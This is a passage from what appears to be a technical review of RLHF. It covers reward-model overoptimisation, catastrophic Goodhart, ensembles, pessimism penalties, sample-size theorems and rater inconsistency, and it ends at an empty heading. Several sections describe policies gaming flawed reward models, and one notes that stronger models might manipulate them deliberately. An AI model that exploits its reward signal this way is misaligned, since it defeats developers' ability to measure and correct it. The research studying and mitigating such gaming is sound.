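Ordinary random error wouldn't make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero. Then the answers with proxy score $s$ have an average true score of

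$$s\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{truth})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 2 has a true quality of 1 on average. The score overstates the gain, but a higher score still means a better answer on average.

Gao and colleagues therefore looked for another cause, and they suspect that the policy writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy can then write answers far longer than any that people compared. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments. They did not expect their policies to manipulate the reward model deliberately, because the models of 2022 were too weak for that, and they warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

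Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) give good evidence for this explanation in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human comparisons of summaries, changing only the random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons of the same kind. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. The models also agreed less and less as RLHF went on. The human comparisons determined how the models scored familiar answers, but the scores of unusual answers depended largely on the random seed.

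### Rare but enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked when a KL penalty can work in principle. They write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$, as with returns on financial investments. It is light-tailed if that chance shrinks at least as fast as some exponential.

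Imagine a policy that copies the reference model, except that with a small probability $p$ it gives an answer whose score is too high by $x$. This raises the average score by about $px$. If the reference model gives such answers with probability $q$, the KL divergence is about $p\log(p/q)$. Suppose the policy is to gain 10 points of average score, so that $p=10/x$:

| Size of error, $x$ | How often the policy uses it, $p$ | KL divergence if $q=e^{-x}$ (light tail) | KL divergence if $q=x^{-3}$ (heavy tail) |
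|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.0 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

With a light tail, raising the average score by 10 points takes about the same KL divergence however extreme the error is, but with a heavy tail, the divergence needed falls almost to zero as the error grows more extreme. The policy in the last row matches the reference model in 99,999 answers out of 100,000, so it's hardly more useful, yet its average score is 10 points higher and its KL penalty is tiny. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy reaches any given average score at any KL divergence above zero, however small. If true value is light-tailed, such a policy can be no better than the starting model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

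The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed weight on the KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of policy. They are more worried about methods that cap the KL divergence or keep adjusting the penalty to hold the divergence near a target.

They also show that a KL penalty can be enough when the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. In that case, weakening the penalty makes the best policy's true value grow without limit.

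The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed. They ran Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia 1.4B on random strings of text, and also ran Starling on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed in most of these tests, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also ran an automated search for strings with extremely high Starling scores. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. The search covered only a tiny part of all possible strings and measured scores, not errors, so it can't rule out heavy-tailed errors.

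If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw still needs an explanation. Kwa and colleagues' best guess is that errors aren't independent of quality. In their example, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for answers with true value between −1 and 1, its error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

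If we keep only the answers that score above 1, their average true value is 0.74. If we raise the cut-off to 3, the average falls to 0.34, because middling answers whose errors raised their scores now far outnumber the really good ones. Scores that are right on average at every level of quality, with no enormous errors, are therefore not enough to prevent overoptimisation.

### Several reward models instead of one

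The usual remedies are combining several reward models, lowering scores that look unreliable, and stopping training early. All three can help, but none removes the effect in general.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Suppose the five give a harmful answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 7.0, and all give a good answer 2.5. The harmful answer has the higher average, 3.0 to 2.5, because one model scored it far too high. It loses if each answer is judged by its lowest score, 1.9 to 2.5, or if half the variance among the five scores is subtracted from the average, about 1.0 to 2.5.

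Coste and colleagues compared these rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues', with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. The ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30%, or up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the lowest-score and variance rules, the researchers saw no overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

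Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons. They used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model to judge whether the chosen summary beat one from the untuned policy. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time on average. Picks by five models that shared their pretraining won 87.3% of the time. Using five separately pretrained models added diversity and raised the win rate to 90%, but required pretraining five language models from scratch.

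In reinforcement learning, the reward models in even the more diverse ensembles shared some flaws. In the human comparisons on helpfulness, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. A policy trained to summarise well wrote summaries twice as long, and one trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. All the reward models in an ensemble favoured these changes, so combining their scores couldn't correct them.

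A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If each of $J$ judges has error variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then the error of their average has variance

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

If judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five judges cuts the error variance by 40%, and averaging even a million would cut it by only half. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) estimated that a panel of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones.

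They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five judges overrate long answers by one point, their scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were one point better. Telling the two cases apart takes outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the one that training on the shared bias would give.

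Afrin and Shihab tested averaging the scores of five judges on 120 mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very weak language model. Compared with single judges, the average raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced how much the score overstated the chosen answer's quality. None of the more sophisticated ways they tried of combining the scores picked clearly better answers than the plain average. The plain average chose a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32.

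Ensembles also often take more computing resources to train or run, as *UMM-RM* (2025) points out. Some versions need fewer. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three separate output layers did about as well as three full reward models. But models that share most of their parameters are also likely to make the same errors.

### Marking down unfamiliar answers

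Subtracting the variance among several judges is an example of pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as giving an answer a lower effective reward where the reward model is uncertain. (Some of the proofs about RLHF rely on the same idea.) Yu and colleagues found a way to do it with only one reward model. They trained a second, small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. On an unusual answer the prediction tends to be poor, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score:

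$$r_{\text{pessimistic}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\big\|P(x,y)-T(x,y)\big\|^2.$$

$T$ is the reward model's internal activity, $P$ is the small network's prediction of it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the small network takes prompts and the language model's answers, but no human labels.

They trained it only on GSM8K problems, then tested it on those and on two other sets. In this table, the first number in each cell is the peak accuracy in per cent and the second is the accuracy with 512 answers to choose from:

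| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak, but on BigBench-Hard, accuracy still dropped by 7.5 points. The method in the last column ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical-looking answer. On the two sets that the small network hadn't trained on, this worked better than any method in the table that used the score, which suggests that the reward model was a poor guide on those tasks. Picking the most typical answer isn't a general solution, though, because it can't help when the language model's typical answer is wrong, and it passes over unusually good answers.

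Neither early stopping nor penalising the score is always better. The peak in the table's first column is the best result that early stopping could achieve, by choosing exactly the right number of answers. On GSM8K that peak is 79.3%, less than the 81.1% that the penalised score still gets with 512 answers. On BigBench-Hard it is 17.3%, well above the penalised score's 11.0%.

Yu and colleagues could find these peaks because all three tests come with correct answers. For open-ended questions, developers would need fresh human ratings throughout the search or training. Without those ratings, they have to guess when to stop, as Chang and colleagues did when they kept the RLHF stage of Rufus-Air short.

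## What has been proved about RLHF, and under which assumptions?

Researchers have proved several theorems that could replace some of this guesswork by showing how many human comparisons developers need before they can trust a trained policy. Most of these theorems bound the policy's shortfall, the difference in average true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. The true reward is the hidden score behind people's choices in the Bradley–Terry model.

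### The first sample-size theorem

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, took the first step towards such a theory. Their reward model is simpler than a real one. A language model without its last layer turns each prompt and answer into a list of $d$ numbers, the features $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

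$$r_\theta(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y).$$

Only the weights $\theta$ change during training. Liu and colleagues give $d$ as 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, a small open language model. Zhu and colleagues assume that some set of weights $\theta^*$ gives the true reward exactly, and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They fit $\theta$ to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, as in ordinary reward-model training.

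Let $g_i$ be the true difference in reward between the two answers in comparison $i$, and $\hat g_i$ the fitted difference. Leaving out a small technical term, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i-g_i)^2}\;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $c$ is a fixed constant. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons. The number $\gamma$ depends on how far apart two rewards can be. If the largest possible difference is $G$, then $1/\gamma=2+e^{G}+e^{-G}$, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of this. The square is about 26 for $G=1$ and 22,600 for $G=5$. When one answer almost always wins, another win reveals little about how much better it is.

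*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) finds that the bounds for methods that gather new comparisons during training also grow exponentially with the reward range. These bounds become useless at moderate reward ranges, which arise in practice because one answer often beats another almost every time. The paper presents the first algorithm that avoids this growth.

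### How one comparison can ruin a policy

The theorem limits the error on pairs that people compared, but a trained policy may favour other answers. Zhu and colleagues show the danger with an example that has four possible answers. Suppose a false claim costs 1 point and politeness earns 0.1 (these labels are invented, but the numbers are theirs):

| Answer | False claim | Polite | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
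| A | yes | yes | −0.9 |
| B | yes | no | −1 |
| C | no | no | 0 |
| D | no | yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and B with C once. The comparisons of A with B measure the value of politeness precisely, but they reveal nothing about false claims, because both answers make one. The single comparison of B with C has to settle that. Under the Bradley–Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the person picks B. The fitted reward then treats false claims as good, and a policy that picks the highest-scoring answer chooses A or B, which is at least 1 point worse than D. The average shortfall therefore settles at about 0.27, however often people compare A with B. (Zhu and colleagues prove that it is at least 0.1.)

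A pessimistic method avoids this by scoring each policy by its lowest average reward under any set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, rather than its average reward under the best-fitting weights. If the true weights are among these, A's score can't exceed its true reward of −0.9. C has neither feature, so its score is always 0. The method therefore picks C or D and loses at most 0.1. D's score depends only on politeness, so it exceeds C's once people have compared A with B often enough.

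In general, Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\times\;(\text{coverage factor}).$$

The coverage factor is small if the comparisons provide plenty of data on the features of the best policy's answers, and large if they provide little. The pessimistic method requires data only on the kind of answers the best policy would give, not on every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can make the shortfall shrink faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$.

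### Can the KL penalty stand in for pessimism?

Developers can't run this pessimistic method directly on a full neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty has a similar effect, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, doubt that the penalty is strong enough, and conjecture that RLHF with a KL penalty can't give a useful bound if the data cover only the best policy.

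They do prove a bound under a stronger condition. Suppose that no policy within a certain KL divergence of the reference model makes any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. Suppose also that the reward model's scores are bounded and its mean squared error on the reference model's answers is $\varepsilon$. Then the trained policy's shortfall, counting the KL penalty, is at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

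This makes precise how accuracy on familiar answers carries over to a new policy, but $C$ can be enormous. If scores lie between −1 and 1 and the KL weight is 0.1, the formula for the best policy can make an answer up to $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as under the reference model. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out such jumps. In the heavy-tailed example with an error of a million points, the policy gave the overrated answer ten trillion times as often as the reference model did.

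Direct preference optimisation needs even more coverage, according to Song and colleagues. The reference model must cover every possible policy, including one that always gives the same strange text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 pieces, so $C$ would have to be at least that large. They show that without such coverage, a policy can fit the data well and still move probability to an answer that the reference model never gives, which makes the policy's KL penalty infinite.

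### A bound that takes the true rewards as given

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies the policy training step instead. It keeps the linear reward and the KL penalty but assumes that the true rewards are available for answers to the training prompts. Here $n$ is the number of prompts, and the proof involves no human choices. The bound covers the error from training on a sample of prompts rather than all of them, but not the reward model's error.

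Their first theorem assumes a "variance floor" $\sigma$. For every policy under consideration, the features of its answers must vary by at least $\sigma$ in every direction, averaged over prompts. Then, with probability at least $1-\rho$, training recovers the true weights exactly if

$$n>\frac{128\,C^4}{\sigma^2}\left(\log\frac1\rho+d\,\log\frac{432\,R\,C^5}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

In this formula, $C$ is the maximum length of a feature vector. $R$ is the maximum length of the weight vectors considered in the proof, which is three times the limit on the length of the true weights.

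With $C=1$, $R=3$ and LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, the variances in all directions add up to at most 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1/4,096. Even if the floor $\sigma$ is that high, $128/\sigma^2$ is about 2.1 billion. At 95% confidence, the bracketed term is $3+4{,}096\times23.8$, or about 97,500. The product is roughly 200 trillion prompts, compared with the 31,000 used in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage.

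This number of prompts is sufficient but not necessary. If each prompt has two possible answers and the difference between their rewards is known, each prompt gives one linear equation for the 4,096 weights, so 4,096 suitably varied prompts would determine all of them. The theorem's number is about 50 billion times what is needed in this favourable case.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real features seldom vary in every direction, so their main result replaces the variance floor with "feature coverage", the assumption that the training prompts nearly cover the features of any answer to any prompt and that the uncovered part shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. Under this assumption, they prove that the shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

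This bound is called dimension-free because $d$ doesn't appear in it, but its constant includes the smallest variance among the directions that the data cover. If the data cover $k$ directions, that variance is at most $1/k$, so the bound still depends on the number of directions. With $C=1$ and $R=3$, true rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the untrained reference model is already within 2 points of the best policy. The bound at 95% confidence falls below 2 only after about 6 billion prompts if the data cover all 4,096 directions, or about 100 million if they cover 100. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the shortfall shrank at the predicted rate, so the theorem may describe how errors fall with more data even though its constants are far too large for planning.

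Li and colleagues warn against applying their bounds in safety-critical areas without accounting for the possibility that the reward model is wrong, because people could then underestimate errors.

### What each assumption demands

The proofs share several assumptions, and developers can check some of them better than others.

The first assumption is correct specification, which means that some setting of the reward model gives the true reward for every answer, including answers that nobody has compared. New comparisons can expose a poor fit, but Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments showed that a reward model can fit familiar answers well and still be wrong about unusual ones. Real reward models also aren't linear, because developers train the whole network. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink as people make more comparisons, and they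 leave open how to remove it.

Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, how often people prefer answer A to B and B to C determines how often they prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the scores in each pair differ by 1 point, so they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no scores fit all three percentages, and the "true reward" in the theorem doesn't exist. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether comparison data fit the model, and warns that the model's guarantees can't be trusted when the data don't fit. Data with only two answers to a prompt can't reveal a violation on that prompt, because any probability between 0 and 1 matches some difference in scores. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people's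 choices probably do violate the assumption.

Coverage is harder to verify, because it concerns a best policy that nobody knows. Developers can sample answers from the trained policy and calculate how much more likely each one is than under the reference model. A huge ratio is a warning sign. But finding only small ratios doesn't rule out large ones, because the sample may miss the answers that have them. More careful labelling can't make up for a lack of coverage. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) considers a fixed pool of unlabelled data. If the best policy uses a feature direction that is missing from the pool, no strategy for choosing what to label can recover it.

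Independent data means that each prompt comes separately from the population the guarantee covers, and that one person's choice doesn't affect another's. Developers can look for repeated prompts and for groups of labellers who make the same mistakes, but they can't test prompts that users haven't written yet. Even weak dependence can matter. If the errors in people's choices have an average correlation of 0.01, then by the same formula as for ensembles of judges, no number of comparisons can measure an average more precisely than 100 independent ones would.

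Finally, many proofs assume exact optimisation, meaning that training finds the best policy for its objective. Li and colleagues also analyse step-by-step training. To keep the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, their bounds require about $n^2$ steps if each step uses all the prompts, and $n^4$ if each uses one. For 31,000 prompts, that is about a billion steps in the first case and $9\times10^{17}$ in the second. Developers can measure whether training has levelled off. In Li and colleagues' linear setting, every point where it levels off is equally good, but nobody has a similar assurance for a full neural network. Imperfect optimisation adds error to the bound, but it can also help when the reward model is flawed, as the gains from early stopping show.

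### What newer proofs assume instead

Xu and colleagues weaken the requirement that the preference model be right. In their bound for ordinary RLHF with PPO, the reward model's error adds directly to the shortfall, and more data for policy training doesn't remove it. Their own method begins with a preference model's prediction of how often people would prefer the new policy's answers to the reference model's. It then corrects this prediction using the recorded choices:

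$$\text{correction}=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\times(\text{actual choice}-\text{predicted choice}).$$

The ratio gives more weight to answers that the new policy makes more likely. If the preference model is right, the corrections average to zero. If it is wrong but the reference probabilities $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are right, the corrections cancel its bias. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two has to be right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute about 0.02 to the bound, apart from constants.

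Xu and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a program to simulate the preferences. When they replaced the preference model with random numbers but kept the reference probabilities correct, the estimate still became accurate as the data grew. When the preference model and the reference probabilities were both wrong, data beyond 800 examples hardly helped.

A company that generated the compared answers with its own model knows the reference probabilities, so it can meet one of the two conditions. The proof still assumes coverage, independent data and a limit on the policy's complexity. Coverage is especially important because the correction divides by the reference model's probability. In practice, Xu and colleagues cap the ratio to keep it from growing extremely large, which makes training more stable but departs from the exact correction.

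Another way to improve coverage is to collect new comparisons from the current policy as it changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version of direct preference optimisation that does this in rounds. After each round the policy is closer to the target, so its next answers are more informative about the target. Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, $R$ the size of the space of weights to search, and $\epsilon$ the error that the developer will accept in the policy's weights. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

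$$n_{\text{fixed data}}\approx\frac{C}{\epsilon^2},\qquad n_{\text{current policy}}\approx\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\;C\log\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

With $C=1{,}000{,}000$, $R=5$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, learning from fixed data would take ten billion comparisons, and learning from fresh data would take about six million. The first batch of fresh data still has to be about as large as $C$. If the starting policy gives the right kind of answer once in a million tries, developers need about a million answers to see it once.

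For this result, Kim and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry choices, a policy with linear features that can match the target exactly, and enough variation in the target's answers in every feature direction. They also assume that someone can label every new batch according to the true preferences. If an AI judge labels the batches instead, the policy converges to the judge's preferences, including its mistakes.

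Kim and colleagues also propose a two-round method whose bound doesn't depend on $C$. Half of its data come from the current policy and half from a set of prompts and answers designed in advance to test every feature direction. The designed set ensures coverage, but developers have to calculate the best mixture of answers for every prompt before training. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a bound that tightens as the comparisons become more varied. It assumes that the comparisons in every round vary enough in all feature directions, which is a form of coverage.

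Other proofs show that methods using fresh data can do well without deliberately seeking out unfamiliar answers. They bound regret, the total shortfall over all rounds of training. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that regret over $T$ rounds can grow as slowly as $\log T$, where an earlier result for general preferences gave $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, these are about 14 and 1,000, apart from constants. The result doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, but it does assume that the developer's model can represent the true preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that regret stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. Its extra conditions on the possible rewards imply that any nonzero shortfall has a minimum size, so the method can eventually stop making mistakes.

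Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, drop the assumption that all labels follow the true preferences. Their labels come from $M$ sources, such as annotators, experts and reward models. Each source's preference probabilities may differ from an ideal judge's, but over $K$ rounds the differences must add up to no more than $\omega$. Their algorithm gives the labels different weights and has regret of about

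$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega.$$

The paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and $\omega=20$, the formula gives 70. The paper also constructs a case where treating every label as correct leads to regret of about $\omega\sqrt K$, or 2,000 with the same numbers.

An $\omega$ of 20 over 10,000 rounds is strict, since it allows each source an average error of only 0.2 percentage points. If a source is off by 5 points every time, $\omega$ reaches 500 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing with $K$. The bound on average regret per round then never falls below 0.05, however many sources are added. Shi and colleagues also assume that the sources' labels are independent once the pair of answers is fixed, and that all the sources approximate one ideal judge. Real disagreements between people therefore count as errors in their theorem.

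## Do human judgements behave as the proofs assume?

Most of these proofs assume that each answer has one hidden score that everyone's choices are based on. This requires people to share the same values and apply them consistently, apart from random errors that become rarer as the gap between two answers' scores grows.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

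Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-to-1 majority means a score gap of $\log 2$, or 0.69. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Because the scores are equal, the comparisons have no effect on policy training, which leaves the reference model's probabilities unchanged.

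Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general test of whether a single score can reproduce people's choices exactly. Around every cycle of answers, the log odds that people prefer each answer to the next must sum to zero. Xing applied the test to 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Circular patterns made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone ($p = 0.008$).

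So no single score fits these votes exactly, but one comes very close. The best fit lost 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 after allowing for chance, compared with 0.082 in the three-rater example. These votes rank whole chatbots, averaged over many people and prompts. Averaging can create or hide cycles, so the result doesn't show how well one score fits the answers to a particular prompt.

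### When the majority gains little and the minority loses a lot

To put numbers on the earlier example of a 60–40 split, suppose that the 60% gain 1 unit from answer A compared with answer B, and the 40% lose 10. The average value of choosing A is

$$0.6\times 1+0.4\times(-10)=-3.4.$$

A still wins 60% of comparisons, so its fitted score exceeds B's by $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and the KL weight is 0.1, the best policy gives A 98% of the time. These choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so the sample-size theorems can apply. But the "true reward" in those theorems then puts A ahead by 0.41, and more comparisons only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

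A better algorithm couldn't fix this using the same data, because everyone would make the same choices if the minority lost 0.1 instead of 10, but A's average value would then be +0.56. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. In their example, a college-advice chatbot learns from its users' feedback. Most of the users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the US, so the chatbot learns to mention them less.

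Their proof that scores rank answers by average chance of winning assumes that developers compare every pair of answers equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score. This average chance is called the Borda count, after an old voting rule, and the method has that rule's quirks. Say 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, A, C. The table shows the Borda counts if the minority is honest, and if it pretends to like A least:

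| Minority's stated ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C (honest) | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| B, C, A (dishonest) | 60% | 70% | 20% |

The minority makes B the winner by lying about C, although 60% of raters still prefer A to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. Developers can cause the same reversal by accident. If the minority really ranks the answers B, C, A, adding C to the answers compared changes the winner from A to B.

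The learned order matches the order of average values when people's disagreements act like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer. The two orders can differ when some answers divide people much more than others, as A does in the first example.

### What voting theory rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can produce a common ranking from every possible set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, order each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. Majority voting on each pair produces no ranking for the three raters above. The Borda count always produces one (sometimes with ties), but the order of A and B can depend on where people rank C.

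In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) proves a similar result for decisions based on a random sample of people and questions, which is how preference data is collected. If each question has three or more possible answers, no rule can reliably follow unanimous preferences, judge each pair of answers independently of the others, and produce an order whenever people aren't evenly split. For yes/no questions, majority voting works well if the sample is large enough. A single comparison is a yes/no question, but a reward model has to rank many answers to the same prompt.

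These theorems apply to elections as much as to RLHF, and they don't show that all rules are equally bad. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the large literature that followed Arrow's theorem, on weaker conditions and other kinds of input, such as grades. Developers who use the standard method choose one of these compromises, even if they don't mean to.

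The Borda count respects unanimity, the least controversial of Arrow's conditions. But Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that Bradley–Terry training can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in many of the sample-size proofs. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply this result to principles instead of people in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, where it means that an answer can get a higher score than another despite being both less helpful and more toxic.

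Here is an invented example. A developer collects three judgements on every pair of answers, two based on helpfulness and one on safety. The reward model has one weight for each quality, and training produces these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 0.354 |
| B | 70 | 40 | 0.060 |
| C | 0 | 80 | −0.501 |
| D | 1 | 81 | −0.503 |

All three judgements favour D over C, but D scores slightly lower because training gave safety a negative weight. A is only a little more helpful than B, yet it wins two judgements out of three, just as B does against C. The judgements don't record how much better an answer is, so the model fits A's lead over B by penalising B's extra safety. The problem gets worse for answers that nobody compared. One with helpfulness 20 and safety 100 would score −0.537, although it is much better than C in both respects.

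More flexible reward models don't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that it can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, if the network's parameters are suitably limited. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the type of network behind language models. But the proofs use worst-case data, constructed so that a model of a given size fails, and they don't show how often real reward models fail. Unanimous preferences are also rare with many raters, so the result matters most when developers use a few written principles.

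Better data can help. In the example, most comparisons trade helpfulness against safety, and in only one pair is one answer better on both. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear reward models respect unanimity if the differences between compared answers all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions in feature space. A different way of combining the comparisons can also help. Ge and colleagues design a rule that always respects unanimity, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a practical algorithm with fewer violations than linear Bradley–Terry training.

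### How steady are the raters?

Raters in three early RLHF projects agreed with each other or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). If people split in the same proportion over every pair of answers, these rates would imply splits between about 75–25 and 87–13.

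High agreement among raters may reflect how they were chosen rather than agreement among people in general. OpenAI chose the raters for InstructGPT partly by how well they matched the researchers' own rankings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". A guarantee based on such ratings would be about the researchers' preferences, as their raters understood them.

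Low agreement can come from different values or from carelessness. To tell these apart, researchers can ask the same person twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for such repeats in two datasets with 100-point scales. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges, and in 20% of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

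In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. Three pairs of prompts were ones the researchers considered equivalent. For these, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, so their inconsistency would not average out over many raters as random inconsistency mostly would. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

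That doesn't show which judgements were right, because removing these raters could also remove people with sincerely permissive views. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models. They also studied ratings of single items, and people may be more consistent when they compare two answers.

### What raters fail to notice

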